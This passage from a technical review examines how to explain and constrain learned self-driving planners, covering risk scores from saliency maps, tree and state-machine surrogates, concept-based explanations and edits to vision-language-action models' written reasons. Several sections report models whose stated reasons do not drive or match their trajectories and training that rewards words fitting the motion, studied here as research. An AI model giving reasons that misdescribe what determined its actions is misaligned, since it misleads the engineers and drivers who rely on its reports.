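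Yang and colleagues then tested whether the maps could predict bad plans. For each scene, they measured how concentrated the planner's reliance was across all the images, how widely it was spread within each image and how unevenly it was divided among the cameras. They combined these measures into a risk score and checked it on the 150 recorded drives in the nuScenes validation set. They counted a collision whenever the planned trajectory overlapped another object in the recording.

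On drives not used to fit the score, its correlation with the planned trajectory's error was 0.30 to 0.34. For collisions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.76 to 0.78. This is the chance that a randomly chosen colliding plan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. Of the tenth of plans with the highest risk scores, about 40% were also in the worst tenth by trajectory error. That is four times the rate expected by chance, but flagging that tenth would still miss about 60% of the worst plans.

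The maps probably do not just reflect how busy the scene is, because the number and layout of visible objects predicted collisions much less well, at 0.55 to 0.64 when fitted and tested on the same drives. For UniAD, the car's own speed correlated more strongly with trajectory error (0.40) than the attribution score did on the same drives (0.30). However, speed did not predict UniAD's collisions (0.51), and combining the attribution score with speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the correlation with error to 0.48.

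There is weaker evidence for the idea behind the score, that relying on too little of the scene is dangerous. Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of each measure where necessary so that higher values always meant more risk. The published correlations therefore show that the pattern of reliance is related to risk, but not that narrow reliance is the dangerous pattern. The most informative measure also differed between planners. The researchers warn against treating the score as a safety certificate.

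An engineer could adapt the search to the generator by measuring the change in the cut-in's weight instead of the change in the plan. LEADER's generator doesn't use camera images, so the search could remove whole road users. With 20 road users, it would test 20 candidates, then 19, and so on, which adds up to 210 sets and 420 runs of the network. At 5 milliseconds per run, this would take about two seconds.

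The search could reveal, for example, that a bus on the other side had drawn weight away from the vehicle cutting in. But the weight can also be low because the generator never learned to use a relevant signal, such as the vehicle's indicator. Removing parts of the scene would not reveal this, because the indicator had no influence on the weight.

### Decision trees

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gap is under one metre. It is a popular surrogate because anyone can trace the questions that led to an output. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani and colleagues, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network that chooses actions.

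According to *MAVIPER* (2022), VIPER first lets the current tree control the system and records the situations it reaches. This matters because a tree makes mistakes the network would not have made, and must then act in the situations that result. VIPER looks up what the network would have done in each situation and adds these examples to its data. It then picks examples at random, favouring situations where the worst action would lead to a much worse outcome than the best, and fits a new tree to them. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best. VIPER does all this once, in advance, and reading the tree afterwards takes almost no computation.

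The method has no theoretical guarantee for trees, and an accurate tree can be very large. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can't work through a deep VIPER tree, although a program can check it. Size is less of a problem for a single incident, since a tree with 20 levels may have a million endpoints, but only 20 questions lead to any one of them. VIPER also handles only separate actions, such as braking or keeping speed, so an engineer using it on a generator would have to sort the weights into classes such as "high" and "low".

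A more serious problem is that a surrogate can match the network almost everywhere except where it matters. Suppose the engineer has 10,000 recorded moments, and a neighbour is about to cut in during 100 of them. The generator gives the cut-in a high weight in 80 of these and a low weight in the other 20, which include the near miss. In the remaining 9,900 moments, the weight is low. (The numbers are invented.)

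A surrogate that always answers "low" agrees with the generator 99.2% of the time. A tree that uses the gap to the car's lane agrees less often, because it wrongly answers "high" in 150 ordinary moments:

| Surrogate | Overall agreement | Agreement on the 80 high-weight cut-ins | Agreement on the 20 low-weight cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "low" | 99.2% | 0 | 20 |
| Based on the gap | 98.4% | 70 | 18 |

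The surrogate with the higher score gives the right output for the near miss, but it can't explain the near miss because it would give the same output for every cut-in. The tree based on the gap separates most of the cut-ins the generator caught from those it missed, which is the difference the engineer wants to understand.

VIPER addresses this problem by picking examples according to the loss a wrong decision would cause. If that loss is about 100 during a cut-in and 0.5 otherwise, cut-ins make up two thirds of the data it uses, instead of 1%. With this weighting, agreement falls to 47% for the surrogate that always outputs "low" and to 91% for the tree. But the losses have to come from somewhere, and in LEADER the obvious source is the critic that trained the generator. If the critic underestimated the loss for this kind of cut-in, that may be why the generator gave it a low weight, and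 the surrogate would then be trained on too few of the same cases.

Even a good tree only suggests an explanation. If its questions lead to "low" because the gap was over one metre, the engineer should test this by narrowing the gap in the recorded scene and running the real generator again. This step would be unnecessary if the tree replaced the network, since its questions would then be the actual reason for each weight. In Waymo's ranking test, however, replacing the network with a tree lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points.

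### Finite-state machines

A decision tree of this kind uses only the current situation, so it can't represent what a recurrent network stores from earlier steps. A finite-state machine can, because it is always in one of a limited number of states. Each state has its own action, and the next observation determines which state follows.

To extract such a machine, Danesh and colleagues first run the network and record its memory and observations. They train two small networks to compress these records into short codes whose entries are each −1, 0 or 1, then insert the small networks into the original one. Each distinct memory code becomes a state. A code with 32 entries has nearly two quadrillion possible values, but the network visits only a small fraction of them. Compression loses some information, so researchers may need to retrain the network slightly, and the machine then describes a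 modified copy of the network rather than the original.

The raw machines had up to about 2,500 states. The researchers simplified the diagrams by merging every stretch in which the next state never depended on the observation, which left only the decision points. They used integrated gradients to find which parts of the screen determined the choice at each point. They then removed branches one at a time, replayed the game and kept each removal if the score did not drop beyond a set limit.

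For the table-tennis game Pong, one decision point was left, and the choice there depended mainly on the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball started in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate fixed routine for each, so the ball's importance did not show that the network was tracking it in order to hit it. With one of the routines removed, the network still achieved the maximum score of 21. In all seven Atari games tested, the researchers could remove every decision point, and the remaining sequence of moves scored as well as before without using the screen.

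The saliency map for Pong accurately showed what the network responded to, but it would have been a mistake to assume that the response served a purpose. An engineer could make the same mistake with a generator if some feature of the road changed its weights but not how the car drove.

These games ran identically every time, so a memorised sequence was enough, which would never be true of traffic. Three control tasks with some randomness are more relevant. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method reduced the network to four states and two decisions without losing any performance. One decision was easy to understand, since it moved the cart right when the pole was falling fast enough to the right. In the spacecraft landing task, the method produced 1,426 states with 195 decision points, 184 of which remained after pruning. When the researchers added randomness to the Atari games,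 different runs mostly passed through different states, so there was little structure to read.

City traffic is probably more like the difficult cases. A machine extracted from LEADER's generator might show that the near miss happened in a state the network had entered several seconds earlier, when a bus braked. A map of the current scene would never show this. But with 20 neighbours moving differently, the same state might rarely recur, and a state seen only once explains very little. Extraction looks more promising for a generator that handles a few neighbours on a motorway.

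### Planners with readable parts

Attribution and surrogates are attempts to explain a network after it is built. The planner of Zeng and colleagues instead produces readable outputs as it works: the predicted positions of other vehicles and a map of the costs it adds up for each trajectory. An engineer can see from the cost map that the planner avoided a patch of road because of its high cost, but not why the network assigned that cost.

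This planner's trajectories collided within three seconds in 0.78% of cases, compared with 1.72% for a network that directly imitated human drivers and 2.21% for the same planner with hand-set costs. However, the readable detections contributed little to the lower collision rate. Adding them in training reduced it only from 1.42% to 1.40%. The improvement to 0.78% came from a penalty that taught the planner to give higher costs to trajectories that broke traffic rules or hit other vehicles.

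Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, identify a weakness in this design. The detections and the cost map are separate outputs of the same network, so the planner may ignore a vehicle that it has correctly detected. Their own planner must use its readable output. It predicts the probability that each small square of road will be occupied over the next five seconds, with separate layers for pedestrians, cyclists and several kinds of vehicle, such as oncoming ones. For each layer and each moment of a possible trajectory, the collision cost is:

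cost = w₁ × p + w₂ × q × speed

Here p is the highest probability of occupancy under the car, q is the highest probability of occupancy within a safety margin around it, and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. If p is 0.3, q is 0.4, the speed is 10 and the weights are 50 and 2, the cost is 15 + 8 = 23. An engineer can trace each part of that sum to a square on the map.

This made driving safer in the researchers' tests. On recorded drives, the planned trajectories collided as follows:

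| Planner | Within 3 s | Within 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 4.33% | 12.29% |
| Learned cost map, as in Zeng and colleagues | 0.72% | 5.22% |
| Readable costs, with prediction trained separately | 0.40% | 2.94% |
| Semantic occupancy | 0.17% | 1.78% |

The planners differ in several ways, so readability may not explain all of the improvement. A fairer comparison is with a version that had the same joint training but used predicted trajectories instead of occupancy, and that version collided in 2.21% of cases within five seconds. In simulations of 80 difficult junction scenes, where hidden vehicles drove into the car's path without reacting to it, the collision rate was 18.5% for that version and 9.8% with occupancy. The difference is about seven scenes, but it is in the same direction as in the larger test, so a readable intermediate output doesn't have to make a planner worse.

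### Attention through a narrow bottleneck

*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) restricts the information used by ChauffeurNet, a Waymo driving network that plans from a drawing of the scene viewed from above. Kim and Bansal first added ordinary attention, a grid of weights like the one in Kim and Canny's network. The resulting maps highlighted almost everything that might matter, and the planned positions became less accurate.

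Their alternative compresses the weighted features from all 2,500 grid cells into a single list of numbers. The list is short, so the network learns to give most cells almost no weight. Adding up the cells' features would lose their locations, so each cell's features also include a code for its position. The road layout, which is hard to compress, reaches the planner through a separate path. The attention maps became much sparser, and the planned positions were slightly more accurate than the original ChauffeurNet's. The position codes made the maps even clearer but slightly reduced that accuracy.

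The separate path limits what the map can explain. Stop signs and crossings are part of the drawn road layout, so they can affect the plan even if the attention map doesn't highlight them. Each cell also contains information from a wide area around it, so a vehicle may influence the plan through a neighbouring cell. In some junction scenes, the map didn't highlight the oncoming lanes. Kim and Bansal couldn't determine whether the network had failed to use those lanes or had used them without the map showing it. An engineer investigating the cut-in would have the same difficulty with a vehicle the map didn't highlight.

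*Multi-Abstractive Neural Controller* (Li, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2023) restricts the network more drastically, by making it divide probability among a few discrete states. These probabilities determine how forcefully the car steers and accelerates towards its goal. When other vehicles cut in at a roundabout in one scene, probability shifted from a state that responded mainly to road edges to one that responded more to vehicles. An engineer could check whether that shift happened before a near miss.

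Their planner stayed much closer to human trajectories than three other networks did, mainly because of its built-in path-following. It came close to other vehicles in 16.2% of cases, compared with 11.0% for a plain image network and 19.0% for human drivers. Using fewer states made the planner easier to interpret but its driving less humanlike. The researchers acknowledge that a state may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

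An earlier paper, *Learning An Explainable Trajectory Generator Using The Automaton Generative Network (AGN)* (Li, Rosman and colleagues, 2021), gives the changes between states a clearer meaning by tying them to named conditions, such as "there is a car in the intersection" and "that car has stopped". After training, an engineer can print the learned rules. The printout omits conditions whose learned weight is below a chosen cut-off, although they still have some influence. Image features also bypass the rules and feed directly into the part that draws the trajectory, so the car may slow down for a reason that appears in none of the rules.

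A LEADER-type generator could have a readable part without such a bypass. Its network would estimate each intention's cost to the car, and a fixed formula would multiply this cost by the belief probability, following the rule for good sampling weights. Suppose the cut-in had a belief probability of 0.01, and the network estimated its cost at 2 and the cost of the vehicle staying in its lane at 1. The products are 0.02 and 0.99, so the cut-in's sampling probability is 0.02, as in the near miss. If the network had estimated the cut-in's cost at 100, the sampling probability would have been about 0.5.

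The engineer could then see that the fault was in the cost estimate and compare that estimate with simulated cut-ins, but would still not know why the network estimated 2. This generator would also need a different kind of training, because LEADER's network is never trained to estimate costs. Only a new driving test could show whether it would keep LEADER's lower collision rate.

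## Can a planner explain itself in concepts or words?

Some planners output an explanation with the trajectory, which could spare engineers from having to reconstruct the cause of a near miss. The explanation may be a set of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", or a sentence, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Both are easier to read than a saliency map. Researchers have recently begun to test whether these explanations help people predict what the car will do, and whether they describe what determined the plan.

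### Choosing a trajectory through named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) makes a planner score its options using a small set of concepts. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) added it to an experimental Motional planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert driving. The original planner generates 146 candidate trajectories and summarises each one, together with the scene, as a list of numbers. A final layer turns each list into a score for how humanlike the trajectory is, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

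CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new parts. A concept classifier converts the list of numbers into a probability for each concept, and a new reward layer computes the score from those probabilities alone:

score of trajectory i = reward layer(concept classifier(summary of trajectory i and the scene))

The rest of the network stays fixed during training. The classifier learns to match concept labels on recorded scenes, and both parts learn to choose the same trajectory as the original planner. One version has eight concepts and another has ten, including turning left, approaching a stopped vehicle and being within three metres of another vehicle. In simulation, adding CW-Net changed the planner's driving performance by less than 1%.

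The classifier was much less accurate than the driving. On average across concepts, it found 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct. Its F1 score for "close to cyclist" was almost zero. Kenny and colleagues argue that a poorly recognised concept can still be informative, because it may point to something the planner never learned.

### Three mistaken beliefs about the car

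The researchers tested CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with the concept probabilities shown on a dashboard display. In three situations, the safety driver, who monitors the car and takes over if necessary, misunderstood why the car had stopped.

The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pickup zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The display instead showed a high probability of being close to another vehicle. When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, that probability fell and the car set off. At another spot, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with similar readings.

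The third case matters most for safety. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had no input for cyclists and had generated trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate emergency system had braked each time. Someone who saw only the successful stops would have trusted the planner more after every test.

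### What people predicted better

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, report an online study in which 120 people followed simulations of these three situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones. All participants then rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement was much lower with CW-Net's explanations (3.37) than with generic ones (5.46). CW-Net's explanations thus reduced agreement with a mistaken belief, but participants did not have to predict anything.

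The 2026 version adds two studies that did ask for predictions. In the first, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings from the track, first without the concepts and then with them. Each time, they chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the situation were different. Understanding improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 members of the public, and people who understood more tended to predict better. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may come from seeing each recording twice.

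The second study had 100 participants and a control group, which saw information about the car's motion instead of concepts. It used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person drove while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers paused each recording and asked three kinds of question. The table shows the results for surprising scenes, such as an unnecessary stop. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and the last column converts it into a probability, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

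| Question | Cohen's d | Chance that a random person with concepts outscores one without |
|---|---|---|
| What are the inputs to the car's system? | 1.29 | 82% |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | 76% |
| What would it do if something changed? | 0.61 | 67% |

The gain was smallest for prediction, which a driver needs most. The large gain on the first question is less impressive because the display shows much of the answer. In unsurprising scenes, the concepts made no clear difference.

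### Helping people and describing the computation

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the concept probabilities are the only input to the reward layer. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) contrasts them with explanations in ordinary language, which are understandable but may be inaccurate. Causal faithfulness is an advantage because an engineer can change a concept probability, recompute the scores and see whether the car would have chosen another trajectory, just as with a generated weight.

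It is less certain that the probability measures what its label describes. Concept-based models can use information outside their named concepts, a problem MIT News calls information leakage. CW-Net's training seems to make some leakage unavoidable. The labels describe a whole scene, so all 146 trajectories in that scene apparently share them. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would then give every trajectory the same probabilities, and the reward layer would have no basis for choosing one. The choice must therefore depend on differences that the labels do not explain. Suppose a braking trajectory gets 0.74 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and a trajectory that continues gets 0.71. The display shows 74%, but the car brakes because of the 0.03 difference, which the label does not explain.

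The track tests also show that an explanation can help without being faithful. In the pickup-zone case, the researchers used a version of CW-Net in which the classifier ran alongside the original final layer and did not influence the trajectory. By their standard, this explanation may be less faithful, yet it led the driver to a correct prediction. In the cyclist case, even a perfect account of the planner would not have explained why the car stopped, because the emergency system had overruled the planner.

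CW-Net can report that a scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but the 2024 version acknowledges that it cannot explain why the network found them similar. The driver at the traffic cone learned that the planner was reacting as if a vehicle were there, but what in the scene caused this remained unknown.

### Editing a model's written reasons

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a trajectory. Many write a reason before they plan. In some designs, the text and the trajectory come from the same image features, but the trajectory does not depend on the text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that such text may explain the action only after the fact. Other designs feed the written reason into the planning step, so researchers can edit it and see whether the trajectory changes.

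In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models: AutoVLA, ORION, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. After each model wrote its reason, they edited the text and computed a new trajectory from the same images. Two of the edits removed the content, by deleting the text or replacing it with dots. The other three changed the stated decision, by rewriting it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negating it with a template, or swapping in a decision from another scene.

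A model may react to any change in wording, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They also blanked out the cameras to get a sense of scale. The table gives each edit's effect on the trajectory as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras:

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Dots | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
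| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of text than on its content. For ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the content of all three changed decisions. A wrong reason could also push its trajectory off course, but deleting the reason had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it.

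The percentages may understate the link. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change that moved the trajectories by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, whereas a car that nudges right instead of left around a stopped lorry may need to move only a metre or so. The measure also doesn't show whether a trajectory moved in a direction consistent with the new text.

Manalu and colleagues therefore also compared the models' unedited reasons with their own trajectories. For scenes in which the text stated a move to the left or right, they checked on which side the trajectory ended. AutoVLA's trajectory matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), which is about chance. The test may wrongly count small manoeuvres as mismatches, since a car that nudges left on a road curving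 right still ends up to the right. Measuring the car's position within its lane would be fairer.

### Removing the object named in the reason

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadows and reflections, then had the model write a new reason and plan again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

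The new reasons consistently stopped mentioning the missing object. This is encouraging, but a program that only captions images would do the same. The trajectory did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its new reason was to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed almost the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is unclear how often they happen.

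*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tests whether models can identify which objects matter. For example, a car may be driving through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The light affects the moving car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about such differences and 1,000 reference trajectories for how the car should move if the scene were different.

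The researchers tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four driving models scored lower than guessing, partly because the researchers' program counted answers it couldn't read as wrong. Alpamayo-1.5 uses the same language model as Cosmos-Reason-2 but scored 33.7 percentage points lower, so training a model to drive may damage its ability to answer questions about driving.

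Accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error across the 13 models (−0.1), but with so few models, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. The comparison also doesn't show whether a particular reason influenced a particular plan. In a more direct test, Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons for the same scene, and its trajectory didn't change. They tried this in only one scene, so it doesn't contradict the average effect that Manalu and colleagues measured over 349.

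### Why agreement is not enough

If a model's written reason determines its plan, the two have to agree, so agreement is necessary for a faithful explanation. For example, text that describes the car yielding can't be a correct account of a trajectory in which the car speeds up.

A planner's text and trajectory can agree because they share a cause, so agreement alone does not show that the text influenced the trajectory. Suppose a model receives the navigation instruction "turn left". It writes "turn left to follow the route" and plans a left turn, but its planning component takes the instruction directly and does not use the sentence. The text and trajectory would always match. Only changing the sentence while keeping the instruction would show that the sentence had no effect. AutoVLA's results fit this pattern. Its text agreed with its direction about nine times out of ten, yet changing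 the stated decision moved its trajectory much less than deleting the text did.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) define the stricter standard in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. If a researcher changes the stated decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", a faithful model must plan a right turn, and the images must not be able to restore the original plan by another route. This would make the text a complete account of the decision, but it would be risky on the road, because if the text omitted a cyclist, the planning step could not use the images to avoid the cyclist. A designer may reasonably prefer a car that can override its stated reason, but must then accept that the reason is sometimes incomplete.

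### Training words and motion to agree

Part of the mismatch may come from the text that models learn to imitate. Developers often have another model write this text after showing it the route the human driver took. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that this encourages the writing model to justify the route it was shown. In one example, it invented a sign requiring a turn. Human raters found severe fabrications in 50% of these explanations, compared with 29% when the model had to reason without seeing the route. A driving model trained on explanations written with the route visible learns to give reasons that fit the manoeuvre, whether or not the scene supports them.

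Foutter and colleagues tried to improve agreement by rewarding it. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, then produces a trajectory. A second network, which they call Pinocchio, checks five links in this chain, such as whether the description fits the image and whether the motion fits the justification. The planner earns more reward when the links are consistent and when its trajectory is close to the human driver's. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

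| Training | All five links consistent | Motion fits the justification | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Reward for trajectory accuracy | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.28 |
| Pinocchio | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised full consistency by 18 percentage points but increased trajectory error by about 4%. Its full consistency was 4 points higher than that of the best alternative. The motion still failed to fit the justification in almost three cases out of ten. The measured consistency gain may be slightly too high, because Google's Gemini model both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the results. On a sample of 100, Gemini's judgments matched the majority human rating 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

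The researchers hoped that consistent reasoning would also help in rare emergencies, so they edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both words and motion in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

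Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can't guarantee faithfulness. A planner can earn the reward by making its motion depend on its words, or by learning to write words that fit the motion it would have chosen anyway. Repeating Manalu and colleagues' edits before and after this training would help distinguish the two.

### What operators and engineers can use

A safety driver has little time to read an explanation. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in a second. In that second, the driver would have to notice a reading of 74% for "approaching stopped vehicle", decide whether it was one of the classifier's many false reports, and take over. Long written reasons take even more time to read, and *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that they also take too long to generate for real-time driving.

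The CW-Net studies support a benefit when people have time to learn how the planner behaves before they need to act on it, but nobody has yet shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. In the cyclist tests, the driver noticed the low reading over several runs and then started later runs more slowly. Participants in the Las Vegas study answered questions about a frozen recording. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports, from the researchers' project page, that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them.

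In the last second, the planned path is probably more useful than the reason for it. Motional's dashboard drew the path on a map with the detected objects. If the path runs through a cyclist, the driver should brake whatever the concepts show. Words can also help if they reliably match the motion, even when they don't cause it. A driver could usually tell from AutoVLA's stated direction which way the car was about to go, while Alpamayo-1.5's would be no help. A driver who relies on such words in ordinary traffic might still be misled in an emergency, because models have had little training on emergencies.

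An engineer with the recording can test the explanation. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes this kind of troubleshooting as a main use of CW-Net. After a phantom stop, the engineer could lower the "approaching stopped vehicle" probability for every candidate trajectory and recompute the scores. If the car would still have stopped, that concept was not needed for the decision. With a VLA, the engineer could edit the written reason and rerun the planner with the same random seed, using a paraphrase as a control, as Manalu and colleagues did.

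A designer could also build named concepts into an attention generator. For each intention of each road user, a classifier would estimate concepts such as "signalling towards this lane" or "blocked by a slower vehicle", and a final layer would compute the score from those estimates alone. Each intention would have its own labels, so the final layer could tell intentions apart without using unlabelled differences. In the near miss, the log might show "signalling towards this lane" at 3% although the indicator was on. If raising that estimate to 95% in a replay also raised the cut-in's sampling probability well above 0.02, the engineer would know that the classifier had failed to recognise the signal. To find out why, the engineer would still have to change the scene, for example by making the indicator brighter or removing a vehicle that partly hid it.

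## Can a planner be made safe without explaining its weights?

After the near miss, the engineer could show that a sampling probability of 0.02 had contributed to it, but not why the network produced that number. A designer can still try to keep such a weight from causing harm by limiting what the weights can do, replacing the network with a readable rule, proving in advance that the network stays within set bounds, or checking the planner's output before the car acts on it. Each method provides some guarantee, but the guarantee depends on an assumption that may be false.

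### Mixing the weights with the belief

A designer can make a planner less dependent on its generator by drawing only some of the samples from the generated distribution and the rest from the belief, as Hesterberg proposed. If a share α of the samples comes from the belief, the sampling probability of any future is:

sampling probability = α × belief probability + (1 − α) × generated probability

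The second term can't be negative, so the sampling probability is at least α × belief probability. The importance ratio therefore can't exceed 1/α. With an equal mix, α is 0.5 and the ratio is at most 2, whatever the network outputs.

In the earlier cut-in example, the cut-in had a belief probability of 0.01, but the faulty generator sampled it with probability 0.001. Mixing the belief and the generator equally raises the sampling probability to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0055, which lowers the ratio of belief probability to sampling probability from 10 to 1.8. The table shows how often a planner with 100 samples correctly slows down. The good generator samples the cut-in with probability 0.5.

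| Share of samples from the belief | Largest possible ratio | Slows down, good generator | Slows down, faulty generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Practically always | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | Practically always | 17% |
| 50% | 2 | 99.9% | 42% |
| 90% | 1.11 | 94% | 60% |
| All | 1 | 63% | 63% |

An equal mix barely hurts the planner when the generator is good, and it makes the planner slow down four times as often when the generator is faulty. But with a faulty generator the planner still slows down only 42% of the time, compared with 63% with no generator, because up to half of its samples are wasted. Drawing 200 samples makes up for this, since about 100 of them come from the belief. If the planner can draw twice as many samples, a designer can therefore add a generator of any quality with practically no increase in the chance of missing the cut-in.

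All of this assumes the belief is roughly right. If a prediction network gives the cut-in a belief probability of 0.0001, the planner may sample it often and still ignore it, because the ratios, which all stay below 2, shrink its estimated cost from 1 to 0.01.

### Mixing with many neighbours

The bound can become too loose to be useful when the car has many neighbours. If the designer mixes each neighbour's distribution separately, each neighbour's ratio is at most 2, but the ratio for the whole future is the product of these ratios. With 20 neighbours, the limit is 2^20, or more than a million.

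In the earlier example, 20 neighbours each had a 0.01 chance of cutting in, and the generator raised each chance to 0.5. Separate mixing gives each cut-in a sampling probability of 0.255. The planner then draws the ordinary future, in which nobody cuts in, about once in 360 samples, and the ratio of that future's true probability to its sampling probability is about 295. Sampling from the generator alone would draw it only about once in a million samples. Even with separate mixing, a planner that takes 100 samples per decision misses the ordinary future in about three decisions out of four.

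The designer should instead mix the distributions of complete futures. For each sample, the program picks the belief or the generator at random and draws all 20 intentions from it. The sampling probability of a future is then half the product of its 20 belief probabilities plus half the product of its 20 generated probabilities. The same derivation applies to this sum, so the ratio for the whole future is at most 2. The program has to use this mixed probability in the ratio for every sample, including those from the generator.

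In the example, about 50 of the 100 samples now come from the belief, and about 41 of those contain no cut-ins. Joint mixing prevents the worst outcome, but the other 50 samples, which come from the bad weights, typically contain ten cut-ins each and have ratios close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the estimate.

Joint mixing also helps planners that change the sampling at every step of the search. Over ten steps, mixing separately at each step allows a ratio of up to 1,024, while mixing whole sequences limits it to 2.

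### Choosing cost weights from a catalogue

A designer has no belief to mix cost weights with, so has to limit them in another way. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, let a network choose only from a catalogue of weight sets they had checked in advance. Their controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short future trajectory against a weighted cost, subject to constraints.

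Each weight set contains seven numbers, such as the penalties for straying from the racing line, missing the target speed and steering abruptly. An automatic search tried about 450 sets in simulation. It rejected any set that broke the controller's limits, for example on acceleration, or let the car stray too far from the line. From the rest, it kept each set that no other set beat at both following the line and holding the target speed. The researchers reduced these to 26 representative sets, some suited to straights, some to bends and some in between. Every 1.6 seconds, the network takes the next three seconds of the planned route as input and picks a set.

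An untrained network, whose choices are more or less arbitrary, controlled a simulated Volkswagen van about as accurately as weights tuned by a human expert. After training, the network achieved a better compromise than any single set of weights in the catalogue, including on a Las Vegas track that the researchers had not used in the search or the training.

Zarrouki and colleagues' evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that even an untrained network "guarantees a safe and optimal performance". The search tested each set of weights separately, keeping it fixed for the whole drive, but a vehicle can become unstable when its controller switches between two sets that each work well alone. The test with the untrained network is reassuring about switching, but it covered only some of the possible switches because the network used only some of the sets.

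The catalogue is small enough to test this properly. There are 26 × 25 = 650 switches, and trying each one at 50 points on a track would take 32,500 short simulations. The 2026 version that Zarrouki and colleagues tested on simulated racing cars can't be checked this way, because its network can set each weight to any value within a range. Even with only ten levels per weight, seven weights have ten million combinations. If a weight's range is 1 to 9, for example, a network output of 0 gives a weight of 5, and a very large output gives almost 9. These ranges keep the weights positive, which keeps the optimisation well behaved.

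Another weakness is that the 2024 controller is allowed to exceed some of its limits, with a penalty, which helps it find a solution. Two of the seven numbers in each set are these penalties, so the network also sets how strictly the limits are enforced. Whether those limits hold therefore depends on the weights, although people often assume that limits in MPC hold whatever the weights are.

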